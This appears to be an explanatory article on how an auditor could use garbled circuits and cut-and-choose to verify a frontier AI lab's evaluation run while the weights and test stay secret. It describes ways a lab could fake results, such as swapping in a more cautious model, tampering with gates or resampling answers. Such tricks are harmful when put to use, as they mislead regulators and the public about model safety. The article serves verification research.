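# Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights: what cut-and-choose on garbled circuits can and cannot check

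## What the auditor of an evaluation run needs to confirm

Companies that build large AI models test them with evaluation runs. In each run, the company asks a model a set of questions, collects the answers and computes a score. The score might show how often the model helps with a cyberattack or how well it answers questions about dangerous biology, so governments, customers and insurers have reason to care about it. They mostly take it on trust, because the company that owns the model (the lab) also runs the test and reports the result. An auditor is an outsider who checks the run.

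The lab will not show the auditor its model. Cryptographers have worked since the 1980s on a similar problem, in which two parties compute something from secrets that neither will reveal. One of their tools is the garbled circuit, an encrypted computation that a second party can run without seeing the values inside it. Another is cut-and-choose, in which one party prepares many copies of something and the other opens a few at random to check that they were made correctly. The question is whether an auditor could use the two together to confirm an evaluation run while the model stays secret.

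### What each side keeps secret

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model answers a question. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the lab's permission or safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists weights among the assets that giving auditors deeper access could expose to leaks, theft or sabotage.

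Labs often withhold the architecture too, meaning the arrangement of layers and operations that use the weights. In August 2026 Google let outsiders test one of its models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, inside a secure enclave, a hardware-protected area of a chip. Even there, some of Google's code stayed closed to inspection, according to Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Labs also keep a model's size secret because it gives competitors a fair idea of what the model costs to run.

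The auditor also needs to keep the test secret. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare a model that has already seen the questions to a student who peeked at the exam, whose perfect score means very little. An auditor who tests through the lab's API, the ordinary online interface to a model, sends every question to the lab in readable form, and only contracts and good faith keep those questions out of the next round of training. Some questions, such as those about weapons, are also sensitive in themselves, and a government auditor's questions may be classified.

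Either the lab must risk handing over the model or the auditor must risk handing over the test, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. In practice, the auditor has taken the risk. The technical report on the Google pilot, which Mint Research summarises, has thirty authors, who know of no case in which a lab gave an outside evaluator readable frontier weights so that a test could stay private.

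### Third-party auditing in 2026

Outside testing of frontier models is now common but shallow. Brundage and colleagues, surveying the field as of December 2025, found that most evaluators get only black-box access, meaning they can send questions and read answers but can't see what happens in between. Contracts are usually confidential and differ between labs. Evaluators are also short of money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes them struggling with the pace of releases and the rising price of computing, and that price matters more when a verification method multiplies the computation.

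Researchers have started to treat the secrecy problem as its own field. On 17 May 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held the AViD workshop (Assurance and Verification of AI Development) alongside a major computer security conference. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how third parties could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights. They focused largely on proving which version of a model is running. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) rates this task as feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

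State legislatures, meanwhile, are moving to require auditors, and Illinois has gone furthest. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an act signed on 6 July 2026 that requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. An earlier version, the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work. To protect trade secrets, it also lets the developer forbid copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises.

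California enacted two laws in September. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from auditing AI. Virginia has only ordered a study of licensing (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would license independent verification organisations nationally (Fortune, 2026).

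The Illinois audit covers a developer's compliance with the act and its internal controls, so a developer could presumably pass without anyone re-checking a single evaluation run. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier labs. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, objected that documents and data would not get them far. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* He may well be right about auditing a whole company, but confirming one evaluation run is a much narrower job that can be stated exactly.

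### The example audit and the four claims

All later calculations use the numbers from one hypothetical audit. The auditor has 500 questions of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of a word). The model has 400 billion weights of 8 bits each, which fill 400 gigabytes. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, so it uses 17 billion weights per token. The auditor will accept a probability of at most 2^-40, about one in a trillion, that a lab cheats in the run without being caught.

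That makes 500,000 tokens and, at one multiplication per weight used, about 8.5 quadrillion multiplications. The model is small by frontier standards, since *AViD Workshop 2026* puts the weights of the most powerful models at several terabytes.

Suppose the questions ask for help with dangerous tasks, and the lab reports that its model refused 480 of the 500, a score of 96%. Write W for the weights, x for the questions, y for the answers, and f for the computation that turns weights and questions into answers. The 96% is sound only if four claims hold:

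1. The weights W match a commitment that the lab published earlier.
2. The inputs x are the agreed questions.
3. The answers are y = f(W, x), for the agreed function f.
4. The score follows from the answers y.

A lab can cheat on any one of these claims and be honest about the other three. It can make the first claim false by running the test on a more cautious version of the model than the one it committed to. Other versions are easy to come by. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, according to a 2025 paper on leaderboards cited by Mint Research. Building variants is not improper, but a score is of little use unless the auditor knows which variant produced it.

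The second claim is false if the lab adds a line to each question telling the model to refuse anything risky. Confirming it also protects the lab. If the auditor could change the questions afterwards, the lab would have no defence against an accusation that its model had failed questions it was never given.

The crude way to cheat on the third claim is to rewrite the bad answers by hand. A subtler way is to exploit randomness. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If a model gives a dangerous answer one time in ten, and the lab secretly runs every question three times and keeps the safest reply, the rate falls to one in a thousand. The agreed f therefore has to fix the randomness. It also has to fix the arithmetic, because graphics chips can give slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order.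 *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions this as one of the obstacles to exact recomputation.

The auditor is supposed to agree on f, but the architecture is a large part of f, and the lab may want to keep the architecture secret too.

The fourth claim is trivial to check for multiple-choice questions, where anyone with the answer key can count the correct answers. With free text, somebody has to decide whether an evasive reply is a refusal. If another AI model does the grading, the auditor needs the same assurances about that second computation.

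Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, instead define verifying an evaluation as making sure that the tester has the correct model, that the process is secure for both parties, and that the test is effective. Having the correct model is claim 1, and security for both parties is a condition on how the auditor checks all four claims. The claims don't cover whether the test is effective, so a run with 500 badly chosen questions can pass every check. They also don't cover whether the committed weights are the ones that customers use, which Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine separately.

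### Commitments, boolean circuits and zero-knowledge

A commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The usual way to make one is with a hash function H, a public procedure that turns data of any length into a short string, usually 256 bits. The lab hashes its weights W together with a long random string r and publishes the result, c = H(W, r). To open the commitment, the lab reveals W and r, and anyone can recompute c and check that it matches the published value.

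Two properties make this commitment useful. It is *hiding* if c reveals nothing about W. Hiding depends on the random string, because if an auditor committed to a yes-or-no answer without one, the lab could hash "yes" and "no" and see which matched. The commitment is *binding* if the lab cannot find another W' and r' that give the same c. For a good 256-bit hash, finding such a pair by trial and error would take around 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer can make.

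If the lab published a single hash of all 400 gigabytes, the auditor would need every weight to check one. A Merkle tree avoids this. The lab cuts the weights into blocks, say 400,000 blocks of one million weights each, and hashes each block together with its own random string. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until a single value remains. The lab publishes this value, called the root, as its commitment, and changing any weight would change the root.

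To open one block, the lab shows that block, its random string, and the neighbouring hash at each level on the way up the tree. With 400,000 blocks there are 19 levels, so the proof is 19 hashes of 32 bytes, or 608 bytes. The proof leaks a little information, because the auditor can use the number of levels to estimate the number of blocks to within a factor of two, and hence the rough size of the model, unless the lab pads the tree with dummy blocks.

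Either way, the lab can open a commitment only by showing what is inside, and the auditor may never see W. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the run used the weights committed to in c, while c stays closed, and providing that evidence is harder than making the commitment.

Garbled circuits also require the computation to be written as a boolean circuit, which is a fixed network of gates that work on single bits. An AND gate gives 1 if both inputs are 1, an XOR gate gives 1 if they differ, and a NOT gate flips a bit. Two gates are enough to add bits a and b, since a XOR b is the last digit of the sum and a AND b is the carry. Longer chains of the same gates multiply 8-bit numbers, and most of what a language model does is multiplying and adding. The circuit has no loops, so every operation needs its own gates.

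A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In the standard illustration, a colour-blind woman holds two balls that feel identical, and a friend tells her that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. Someone who is bluffing guesses right half the time, so a bluffer has a 2^-40 chance of giving 40 correct answers in a row, the same bound as in the example audit. She ends up sure that the colours differ, without knowing which ball is red. An auditor would like to be convinced of claim 3 in the same way, without learning anything else.

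### How far each side will go to cheat

Whether a protocol is safe depends on what its designers assume about the people using it. Cryptographers distinguish three kinds of adversary.

A *semi-honest* adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from it. For example, a semi-honest auditor runs every step as agreed but keeps all the messages and later tries to work out the weights from them. A *covert* adversary cheats only if it is unlikely to be caught. A covert lab might swap in a more cautious model at a 1% risk of exposure, but not at 50%. A *malicious* adversary may do anything. A malicious lab might swap the model regardless of the risk of exposure, send corrupted messages, and stop partway through the protocol if that helps.

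Auditors make a similar assumption, usually less precisely. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits. At the first, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. At the second, the auditor gathers direct evidence over months but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them. Only the fourth is meant to withstand a well-funded company that exploits every opportunity to cheat, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged it infeasible.

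The covert lab looks like the most realistic of the three, but how well the threat of exposure deters it depends on the consequences of being caught. According to Levi and colleagues, the Illinois act caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is little to a company with revenue above $500 million. Most of the deterrence would have to come from loss of reputation. The example audit, with its bound of 2^-40, assumes a malicious lab and so does not rely on deterrence.

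In the proposal, the lab builds many garbled copies of the model's computation and commits to all of them. The auditor opens a random selection to check that the lab built them correctly and runs the rest on the 500 questions.

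## How a garbled circuit computes on two secrets

Andrew Yao devised garbling in the 1980s. One party, the garbler, encrypts a boolean circuit, and the other, the circuit evaluator, runs it. In an audit, the lab would be the garbler, with the weights W as its secret, and the auditor would be the circuit evaluator, with the questions x as its secret.

Yao's protocol went about twenty years without a full published proof of its security. Lindell and Pinkas (2006) gave a complete description of the protocol's steps and what they believed was the first such proof in *A Proof of Security of Yao's Protocol for Two-Party Computation*.

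### One AND gate

Every wire in a boolean circuit carries a 0 or a 1. For each wire, the lab picks two random strings, called wire labels, one to stand for 0 and one for 1, and keeps secret which is which. The labels are usually 128 bits long. The auditor will hold exactly one label per wire, and because both labels are random, it doesn't reveal whether the wire carries a 0 or a 1.

For each gate, the lab gives the auditor a table with four rows, one for each combination of input bits. Each row holds the label of the correct output bit, encrypted under the two input labels for that combination. With one label for each input wire, the auditor can decrypt one row, and the label inside serves as one of the two keys for the next gate.

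Take an AND gate whose first input, a, is one bit of a weight and whose second input, b, is one bit of a question. To keep the arithmetic short, let the labels be three-digit numbers:

- wire a: 417 stands for 0, and 862 for 1
- wire b: 238 stands for 0, and 593 for 1
- output wire c: 705 stands for 0, and 364 for 1

To encrypt a row, the lab multiplies the two input labels, keeps the last three digits, adds the output label and again keeps the last three digits. This toy cipher is much too weak for real use. Real garbled circuits replace the multiplication with a hash function or a standard cipher such as AES.

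| a | b | a AND b | Product of input labels | Output label | Encrypted row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 205,156 | 705 | 861 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 511,166 | 364 | 530 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 99,246 | 705 | 951 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 247,281 | 705 | 986 |

The auditor receives only the last column. Suppose the weight bit and the question bit are both 1, so the auditor holds 862 and 593. Their product ends in 166, and 530 − 166 = 364, which is the label for the output.

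The auditor knows to use the second row because the lab sorted the rows by whether the labels are even or odd: even-even, even-odd, odd-even, odd-odd. On each wire one label is even and the other odd, and the lab decides at random which stands for 1, so a row's position doesn't reveal which bits its labels stand for. Real schemes use the last bit of each label in the same way.

If c is an output of the whole circuit, the lab also sends a decoding table showing that 705 means 0 and 364 means 1. The auditor gets no such table for any other wire, so if c is not an output, the auditor can't tell whether 364 means 0 or 1.

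### How the auditor gets its labels

The lab knows its own weight bit, so it sends the label for that bit, 862. Getting the auditor the label for its bit is harder. If the auditor asked for "the label for 1", the lab would learn that bit and, over repeated requests, the whole question. The lab also can't send both labels, 238 and 593, because the auditor could then run the circuit on either value.

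Oblivious transfer solves this. It is a protocol in which a receiver gets one of two messages and the sender does not learn which. Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek (2018), in *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, give a simple version built on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt:

1. The auditor creates one normal key pair, and also draws a second public key at random, without a secret key to match.
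2. To get the label for 0, the auditor sends the working public key first and the useless one second. To get the label for 1, the auditor reverses the order.
3. The lab encrypts the 0 label under the first key and the 1 label under the second, and returns both.
4. The auditor decrypts the one that it can.

The lab sees two public keys that look alike, so it can't tell which label the auditor has read. This version relies on the auditor to draw the second key honestly. A malicious auditor could create two working pairs and read both labels, so a lab with valuable weights would insist on a stronger version that prevents this.

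The parties need one transfer for each bit of the questions. If a token is an 18-bit number, which allows a vocabulary of about 262,000, the questions in the example audit contain 9 million bits. A technique from 2003 needs only a fixed number of slow public-key operations, on the order of a hundred, for the whole batch, plus two or three hashes per transfer. One practical reason to make the lab the garbler is that it can then send the labels for the weights directly, so their 3.2 trillion bits need no transfers.

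### A neuron with two weights

A neuron in a language model multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. The smallest interesting one has two one-bit weights, w1 and w2, and two one-bit inputs, x1 and x2. Multiplying single bits is the same as AND, so the circuit has four gates:

- p1 = w1 AND x1
- p2 = w2 AND x2
- last digit of the sum = p1 XOR p2
- carry = p1 AND p2

The lab picks sixteen labels for the eight wires and encrypts four tables. Suppose its weights are 1 and 0, and the auditor's inputs are 1 and 1. The lab sends the labels for w1 = 1 and w2 = 0, and the auditor gets the labels for its own two inputs by oblivious transfer. The auditor uses the first two tables to get labels for p1 and p2, then uses those labels to decrypt one row in each of the last two tables. The decoding tables map the final labels to a carry of 0 and a last digit of 1, so the sum is 1.

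The auditor now knows that exactly one of the two weights is 1, but not which. If the inputs had been 1 and 0, the sum would have been w1 itself. Garbling hides the values inside the computation, but not what the output reveals about them. This leak matters much less for a large model. Even if all 500,000 tokens in the example audit were answers, they would hold 9 million bits, compared with 3.2 trillion bits of weights.

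### Free XOR and half gates

With 128-bit labels, each row takes 16 bytes, so a four-row table takes 64. Network traffic is usually the main bottleneck in running a garbled circuit, so cryptographers have reduced the number of bytes per gate in several steps.

In an early optimization called row reduction, the lab chooses one of the output labels, rather than picking it at random, so that the first encrypted row is all zeros. The lab then doesn't need to send that row.

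*Improved Garbled Circuit* (Kolesnikov and Schneider, 2008) showed how to evaluate XOR gates without a table or decryption. The garbler, here the lab, chooses a single secret string R for the whole circuit and makes the two labels on every wire differ by R. If a wire's 0 label is A, its 1 label is A ⊕ R, where ⊕ is XOR applied bit by bit. For an XOR gate whose input wires have 0 labels A and B, the lab sets the output wire's 0 label to A ⊕ B. The auditor then XORs the two input labels it holds to get the output label.

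Four-bit labels are enough to check this. Let R = 1011, A = 0110 and B = 0011. The labels for a = 1 and b = 1 are then A ⊕ R = 1101 and B ⊕ R = 1000, and the output labels are A ⊕ B = 0101 for 0 and A ⊕ B ⊕ R = 1110 for 1. An auditor who holds the labels for a = 1 and b = 0 computes 1101 ⊕ 0011 = 1110, the label for 1. With a = 1 and b = 1, the two copies of R cancel, and 1101 ⊕ 1000 = 0101, the label for 0. NOT gates need no garbled table either, since the lab only has to swap which label means 0 and which means 1.

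AND gates still needed three rows until Zahur, Rosulek and Evans (2015), in *Two Halves Make a Whole*, got them down to two without giving up free XOR. A half gate, in their terms, is an AND gate for which one of the parties knows one of the inputs. It needs only two rows, and row reduction removes one of those. To turn an ordinary AND gate into two half gates, the lab picks a random bit r and uses the identity

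a AND b = (a AND r) XOR (a AND (r XOR b)).

The lab knows r, so the first part is a half gate. If r is 0, the lab garbles a gate that always gives 0, and if r is 1, a gate that copies a.

The second part is a half gate if the auditor knows r XOR b. Revealing this bit is safe because r is random and the auditor never sees r alone. The lab doesn't have to send it separately, because it sets r to the last bit of the 0 label on wire b, so the last bit of the label the auditor holds for that wire is r XOR b. When that bit is 0, the output must be 0, and the auditor decrypts C, the 0 label of the second half gate. When it is 1, the output must equal a, so the auditor decrypts C ⊕ A and XORs it with its label for a, which gives C if a is 0 and C ⊕ R if a is 1.

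XOR gates need no ciphertexts, including the one that joins the two halves, so each AND gate needs two 16-byte ciphertexts, or 32 bytes in total. The tradeoff is that the auditor has to compute two hashes per AND gate instead of one.

| Method | Bytes per XOR gate | Bytes per AND gate | Bytes for the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-row tables | 64 | 64 | 256 |
| Row reduction | 48 | 48 | 192 |
| Row reduction and free XOR | 0 | 48 | 144 |
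| Half gates | 0 | 32 | 96 |
| Sliced labels | 0 | about 25 | about 74 |

Zahur and colleagues also proved that no scheme of the kind then known could use fewer than two ciphertexts per AND gate. Rosulek and Roy later avoided that limit in *Three Halves Make a Whole* by cutting the labels in half, which gives the last row of the table. Acharya, Azari and colleagues report in *Securely Instantiating 'Half Gates' Garbling in the Standard Model* that half gates are still widely used, and the example audit uses the half-gates figure of 32 bytes per AND gate.

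### Why a garbled circuit works only once

If the auditor asks a second question and the lab reuses the same garbled circuit to save effort, the auditor ends up with both labels for each input bit that differs between the two questions. In the neuron, someone with both labels for x1 and x2 can run the circuit on (1, 0) to learn w1, then on (0, 1) to learn w2.

With free XOR, an auditor who has both labels of any one wire can XOR them to get R, which gives the second label of every other wire. The auditor can then run each AND gate on all four combinations of input labels. Three combinations give the same output label, and the fourth, where both inputs are 1, gives a different one. This reveals which bit each label on those wires stands for, including the labels that the lab sent for its weights. A single leaked label can therefore reveal the whole model, so the lab must garble the circuit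 afresh for each of the 500 questions or garble one enormous circuit that takes all of them at once.

A badly built scheme can leak R even without reuse. Guo, Katz and colleagues found in *Better Concrete Security for Half-Gates Garbling (in the Multi-Instance Setting)* that existing implementations, which used AES in a particular way for speed, got weaker as circuits grew. With labels of k bits and C AND gates, an attacker could find R in about 2^k / C steps. For 80-bit labels and a billion gates, they estimated that an attack would cost about $3,500 in cloud computing.

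The example audit has 8.5 quadrillion multiplications. Even if each needed only one AND gate, and it needs far more, the formula puts an attack on 128-bit labels at about 2^75 steps instead of 2^128. That is a thin margin for weights a foreign intelligence service might want. Guo and colleagues also published a fix that causes very little slowdown, and any lab garbling at this scale would need it.

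### The guarantee against a semi-honest lab

The 2006 theorem covers only semi-honest parties. Lindell and Pinkas proved that if f is deterministic and the encryption and oblivious transfer are secure, then each party has a simulator, a program that is given only that party's input and output and produces messages that no efficient test can distinguish from the real ones. A party therefore can't work out anything from the real messages that it couldn't have worked out from its own input and output.

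The output equals f(W, x), except with negligible probability. The auditor learns nothing about W from the tables and labels beyond what the output reveals. The lab receives only the oblivious-transfer messages and, in the standard protocol, the final output, which the evaluator (here the auditor) sends back. An auditor with a secret test would omit that last step, because the output often reveals the test.

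Using that last guarantee to support claim 3, that the answers are y = f(W, x), would be close to circular in an audit. The theorem assumes that the garbler garbles correctly, and the auditor is trying to find out whether the lab did.

The theorem also assumes that the circuit is public. Both parties know every gate and how the wires connect, so Yao's protocol hides the weights but not the architecture. A universal circuit can hide the architecture too, by taking the description of another circuit as a secret input and simulating it. Kolesnikov and Schneider used free XOR to make universal circuits up to four times more efficient. A lab that used one would reveal only the size of its circuit, but the auditor would have no agreed f to check against.

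### How a malicious lab can garble a different function

Go back to the AND gate and suppose that the lab encrypts 705, the label for 0, in all four rows. The second row becomes 166 + 705 = 871, and the other three stay as they were:

- honest table: 861, 530, 951, 986
- tampered table: 861, 871, 951, 986

The number 871 looks no more suspicious than 530. The auditor still holds 862 and 593 but now decrypts 705 and carries on. If this is the first gate of the neuron, p1 is 0 and the sum comes out as 0 instead of 1. The lab sent the correct label for its weight, but the tampered gate gives the same result whatever the weight is. So checking that the lab fed in the committed weights would not be enough, because the lab could garble gates that ignore them.

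Half gates don't prevent this either. The construction by Zahur and colleagues covers AND, OR, NAND, NOR and the versions with one input inverted, and the circuit evaluator follows the same procedure for each. Where the agreed circuit has w AND x, the lab can garble (NOT w) AND x. The table is the same size and looks just as random, but the computation uses the opposite of that weight bit. A lab that did this for selected bits could feed in the weights of the model it sells and get the answers of a more cautious model with the same architecture.

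A cruder lab could make the whole circuit return a refusal to every question, using a construction from the security proof. To simulate what the circuit evaluator sees, Lindell and Pinkas build a fake circuit in which all four rows of each gate hold the same label, so that it always produces one fixed output. They prove that no efficient test can distinguish the fake from a real circuit that gives that output. This property protects an honest lab's weights, but it also hides a dishonest lab's fake circuit. An auditor who receives 500 refusals can't tell from the tables whether they came from a cautious model or from a circuit that contains no model. Harmless questions mixed into the test would expose this crude version, but not the cautious substitute.

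Lindell and Pinkas (2007), in *An Efficient Protocol for Secure Two-Party Computation in the Presence of Malicious Adversaries*, treat an incorrect circuit as the first problem to solve in making Yao's protocol safe against malicious parties. Such a circuit can also expose the auditor's secrets. Evans and colleagues point out that a malicious garbler can build a circuit whose output contains the other party's entire input, so an auditor who published the output might reveal the test.

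If the auditor garbled the circuit and the lab ran it, the lab could no longer change the function, but a malicious auditor could garble one whose output leaks parts of the weights. The lab would also need an oblivious transfer for each of its 3.2 trillion weight bits. If the lab garbles instead, the auditor needs a way to inspect the encrypted tables without seeing the weights. Cut-and-choose provides this by having the lab open some copies of the circuit that nobody will run.

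## How opening a random subset catches a wrong circuit

An auditor that holds both labels on every wire of a circuit can check each gate, but it could also read any weights fed into that circuit, so it never runs a circuit it has inspected. The lab must build n copies of the circuit, each with fresh random labels, before it learns which ones the auditor will open. The auditor then opens some copies (the check circuits) and runs the others (the kept circuits).

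This idea was folklore among cryptographers until 2007, when Lindell and Pinkas published a full protocol with a security proof. They warned that the naive version is not secure, and several of the steps below each fix a particular security flaw.

### The steps and their order

In an audit, the protocol would run like this:

1. The lab draws n short random seeds. It uses a public procedure to stretch each seed into all the labels for one copy, and garbles the agreed computation f with them.
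2. The lab sends the auditor a hash of each garbled copy and commitments to the labels on the input wires.
3. The auditor gets the labels for its questions, in every copy, by oblivious transfer.
4. The two sides toss coins to decide which copies to open.
5. The lab sends the seed of each check circuit. The auditor garbles f again from that seed and compares the hash. A single mismatch ends the audit.
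6. The lab sends each kept circuit in full, along with the labels for its weights. The auditor checks the circuit against its hash and runs it.
7. The auditor works out one answer from the outputs of the kept circuits.

Opening a check circuit reveals nothing about the weights. The seed determines the labels and the tables, but the lab never sends the labels that would show which weights it has. The auditor must know f to garble it again, however, so this check works only if the lab discloses the architecture.

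The lab has to commit to the garbled circuits before the coin toss. If the auditor named the check circuits first, the lab would garble those honestly and tamper with the rest. Once the auditor holds the hashes, the lab can't swap a copy. The lab must also commit to the input labels. Lindell and Pinkas point out that a garbler may be able to build a circuit that opens correctly with one set of input labels and incorrectly with another. A lab could then show the auditor the good set for the check circuits and use the bad set in the kept ones.

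The lab can also cheat during oblivious transfer. Suppose it supplies a correct label for 1 on the first bit of the test, and junk for 0. The auditor notices nothing if the bit is 1, but if it is 0, the auditor can't run any of the circuits and has to stop, which tells the lab what the bit was. In the 2007 protocol, the auditor splits each question bit into several random bits that XOR to the real one, so the chance of having to stop hardly depends on the questions. In its more efficient form, this quadruples the number of transfers, from 9 million to 36 million in the example audit. Lindell and Pinkas instead merged the transfer with the check in *Secure Two-Party Computation via Cut-and-Choose Oblivious Transfer* (2011). In a single transfer, the auditor gets both labels for each copy it will open and one label for each copy it will run, so it finds junk labels when it checks the opened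 copies.

For the coin toss, the auditor picks a random string of n bits and sends a commitment to it, and the lab does the same. Both then open their commitments and XOR the strings. If the fifth bit of the result is 1, the fifth copy is a check circuit. Because neither side can change its string after seeing the other's, the result is random as long as one of the strings is.

If a cheating lab were the only concern, the auditor could choose the subset alone. Lindell and Pinkas added the joint coin toss so they could prove that a cheating auditor learns nothing beyond the output. The simulator in their proof prepares some correct circuits and some fakes that always give a fixed output, and it has to bias the toss so that the auditor opens the correct ones and runs the fakes.

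### Six copies by hand

Suppose the lab garbles six copies, and the auditor opens three at random and takes the majority answer from the other three. A lab that wants a false answer gains nothing from one bad copy, because the good copies outvote it. With two bad copies, the lab wins if the auditor leaves both unopened. There are 20 possible sets of three unopened copies, and 4 of them contain both bad copies and one of the four good ones, so the lab has a 20% chance. With three bad copies it wins in only 1 case out of 20, so two is its best choice.

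When the three kept circuits disagree, the auditor has proof that the lab cheated, but the protocol still requires it to accept the majority answer and say nothing, because a protest can reveal part of the test. *Fast Cut-and-Choose-Based Protocols for Malicious and Covert Adversaries* (Lindell, 2015) describes a garbler who builds one bad copy that computes f correctly if the first bit of the other party's input is 1 and returns garbage if it is 0. That copy survives the check half the time. If the other party then complains about inconsistent answers, the garbler knows that the bit was 0. A lab could have the copy test for something more useful, such as whether any question mentions a certain pathogen.

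A real auditor might reasonably protest anyway. Its job is to catch the lab, and giving up one bit out of 9 million to do so could be worthwhile. An auditor willing to protest would also need fewer copies, because a false answer would get through only if every kept circuit were bad.

### With a majority vote: 128 copies

The same counting works for any n. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a. If the auditor opens half the copies, the lab needs just over half of the n/2 kept circuits to be bad, so it builds about n/4 bad copies. It escapes only if all the copies that the auditor opens come from the 3n/4 good ones, and the chance of that is about

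C(3n/4, n/2) / C(n, n/2).

For large n, the numerator is close to 2^(0.689n) and the denominator to 2^n, so the ratio is about 2^(-0.311n). With 128 copies, the lab needs 33 of the 64 kept circuits to be bad. The exact probability that none of those 33 is opened is C(95, 64) / C(128, 64), or about 2^-41, which meets the example audit's bound of 2^-40.

The figure of 128 dates from 2011, when Lindell and Pinkas introduced a better bound along with a new form of oblivious transfer. The 2007 analysis guaranteed only 2^(-n/17), which meant 680 copies. Later work showed that opening 60% of the copies instead of half reduces the number to 125, and that no other fraction does better under a majority vote. This saves a little bandwidth but requires more computation. By Lindell's count, checking a gate takes four encryptions and running it takes one, so the total rises from 832 encryptions per gate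 to 850.

Generating and running the copies of the garbled circuit takes nearly all of such a protocol's time. In one implementation that Lindell cites, it took 99.999% of the time on a large computation. Cutting the number of copies to a third therefore makes the whole protocol about three times faster.

### With one good kept circuit: 40 copies

Lindell made that reduction by replacing the vote with a penalty. For each output wire, the lab has to use the same two labels in all n copies. If the kept circuits agree on an output bit, the auditor gets only one of that wire's two labels. If two of them disagree, it gets both, which it could never get from correct circuits.

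The two sides then run a second, much smaller secure computation. The lab enters its secret input, the weights, and the auditor enters a pair of labels. If the pair is genuine, the auditor receives the weights and computes f(W, x) itself. If not, it receives nothing. The lab can't tell which happened, so it no longer learns anything about the questions by planting a trick copy. The auditor must wait until after this second computation to open the check circuits, because an opened circuit shows both output labels. By then it has already fixed its choice of check circuits.

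A false answer now gets through only if every kept circuit is bad and every check circuit is good. If the auditor tosses a separate coin to decide whether to open each circuit, the lab has to guess all n tosses, and its chance of success is 2^-n. If the auditor always opens exactly half, the lab's chance is 1 / C(n, n/2), which is slightly worse for the auditor.

| Rule | Lab's best chance with 6 copies | Copies needed for 2^-40 |
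|---|---|---|
| Open half, take the majority | 1 in 5 | 128 |
| Open half, one good kept circuit is enough | 1 in 20 | 44 |
| Toss a coin for each copy, one good kept circuit is enough | 1 in 63 | 40 |

The last row has 63 cases and not 64 because the auditor has to keep at least one circuit to run.

The second computation relies on a majority vote, so it needs about 120 copies of its circuit, but that circuit has only one AND gate for each bit of the lab's input. For 3.2 trillion weight bits, all 120 copies have 384 trillion AND gates. One copy of the main circuit has more than 8.5 quadrillion, so the second computation adds little work.

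The penalty is a bigger obstacle, because a lab caught this way loses its model to the auditor. An honest lab could lose its model too, if a software fault garbled one gate wrongly in one copy and the auditor happened to keep that copy. Labs would adopt the protocol to keep their weights secret, so many would probably reject this penalty. The auditor would also need secure storage ready for 400 gigabytes of weights, even though it might never receive them.

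At about the same time, Huang, Katz and Evans avoided both the vote and the penalty in *Efficient Secure Two-Party Computation Using Symmetric Cut-and-Choose*. Each side garbles n copies, opens half of the other side's, and runs the rest. A party accepts an output bit only if at least one of the other side's circuits and at least one of its own gave that bit. An honest party's own circuits are all correct, so it gets the right answer as long as one of the other side's unopened circuits is correct.

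Each party also needs to know what its own circuits returned when the other party ran them. For every output wire and each possible bit, it picks a secret and splits it into n shares, one per copy of the circuit, so that any n/2 + 1 shares recover the secret. Opening half the copies gives the other party n/2 shares of each secret, and running one good kept copy gives it the last share it needs for each bit that copy returns. If the other party knows the secret for a bit, it has seen at least one circuit return that bit.

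This doubles the total number of copies, but the two sides work in parallel, and Huang and colleagues expected the protocol to run up to three times faster than the majority protocols. It is poorly suited to an audit, though, because the auditor would have to garble a frontier model n times on its own machines, and the lab would need oblivious transfers for its weights too.

### Seeds, bandwidth and the best split

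Opening a copy uses almost no bandwidth. The lab sends a 32-byte hash at the start and a 16-byte seed later, 48 bytes in all, however large the circuit is. It has to send a kept circuit in full, at 32 bytes per AND gate. Zhu, Huang and colleagues, in *The Cut-and-Choose Game and its Application to Cryptographic Protocols*, use r for the ratio of bytes sent for a kept circuit to bytes sent for an opened one. A circuit that encrypts one block of data with AES has 6,800 AND gates, so r is about 4,500. One question in the example audit takes 17 trillion multiplications, and even if each needed only one AND gate, r would be about 11 trillion.

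Seeds don't reduce the computation. The lab still garbles every copy, and the auditor garbles every check circuit again, which takes more work than running it.

When bandwidth is the scarce resource, it pays to garble more copies and keep fewer. Suppose one good kept circuit is enough, and the auditor keeps e copies out of n. The lab then has to guess exactly which e copies those are, so its chance is 1 / C(n, e). These combinations all reach 2^-40:

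| Kept circuits, sent in full | Copies the lab garbles | Copies the auditor garbles again |
|---|---|---|
| about 20 | 40 | about 20 |
| 10 | 78 | 68 |
| 7 | 181 | 174 |
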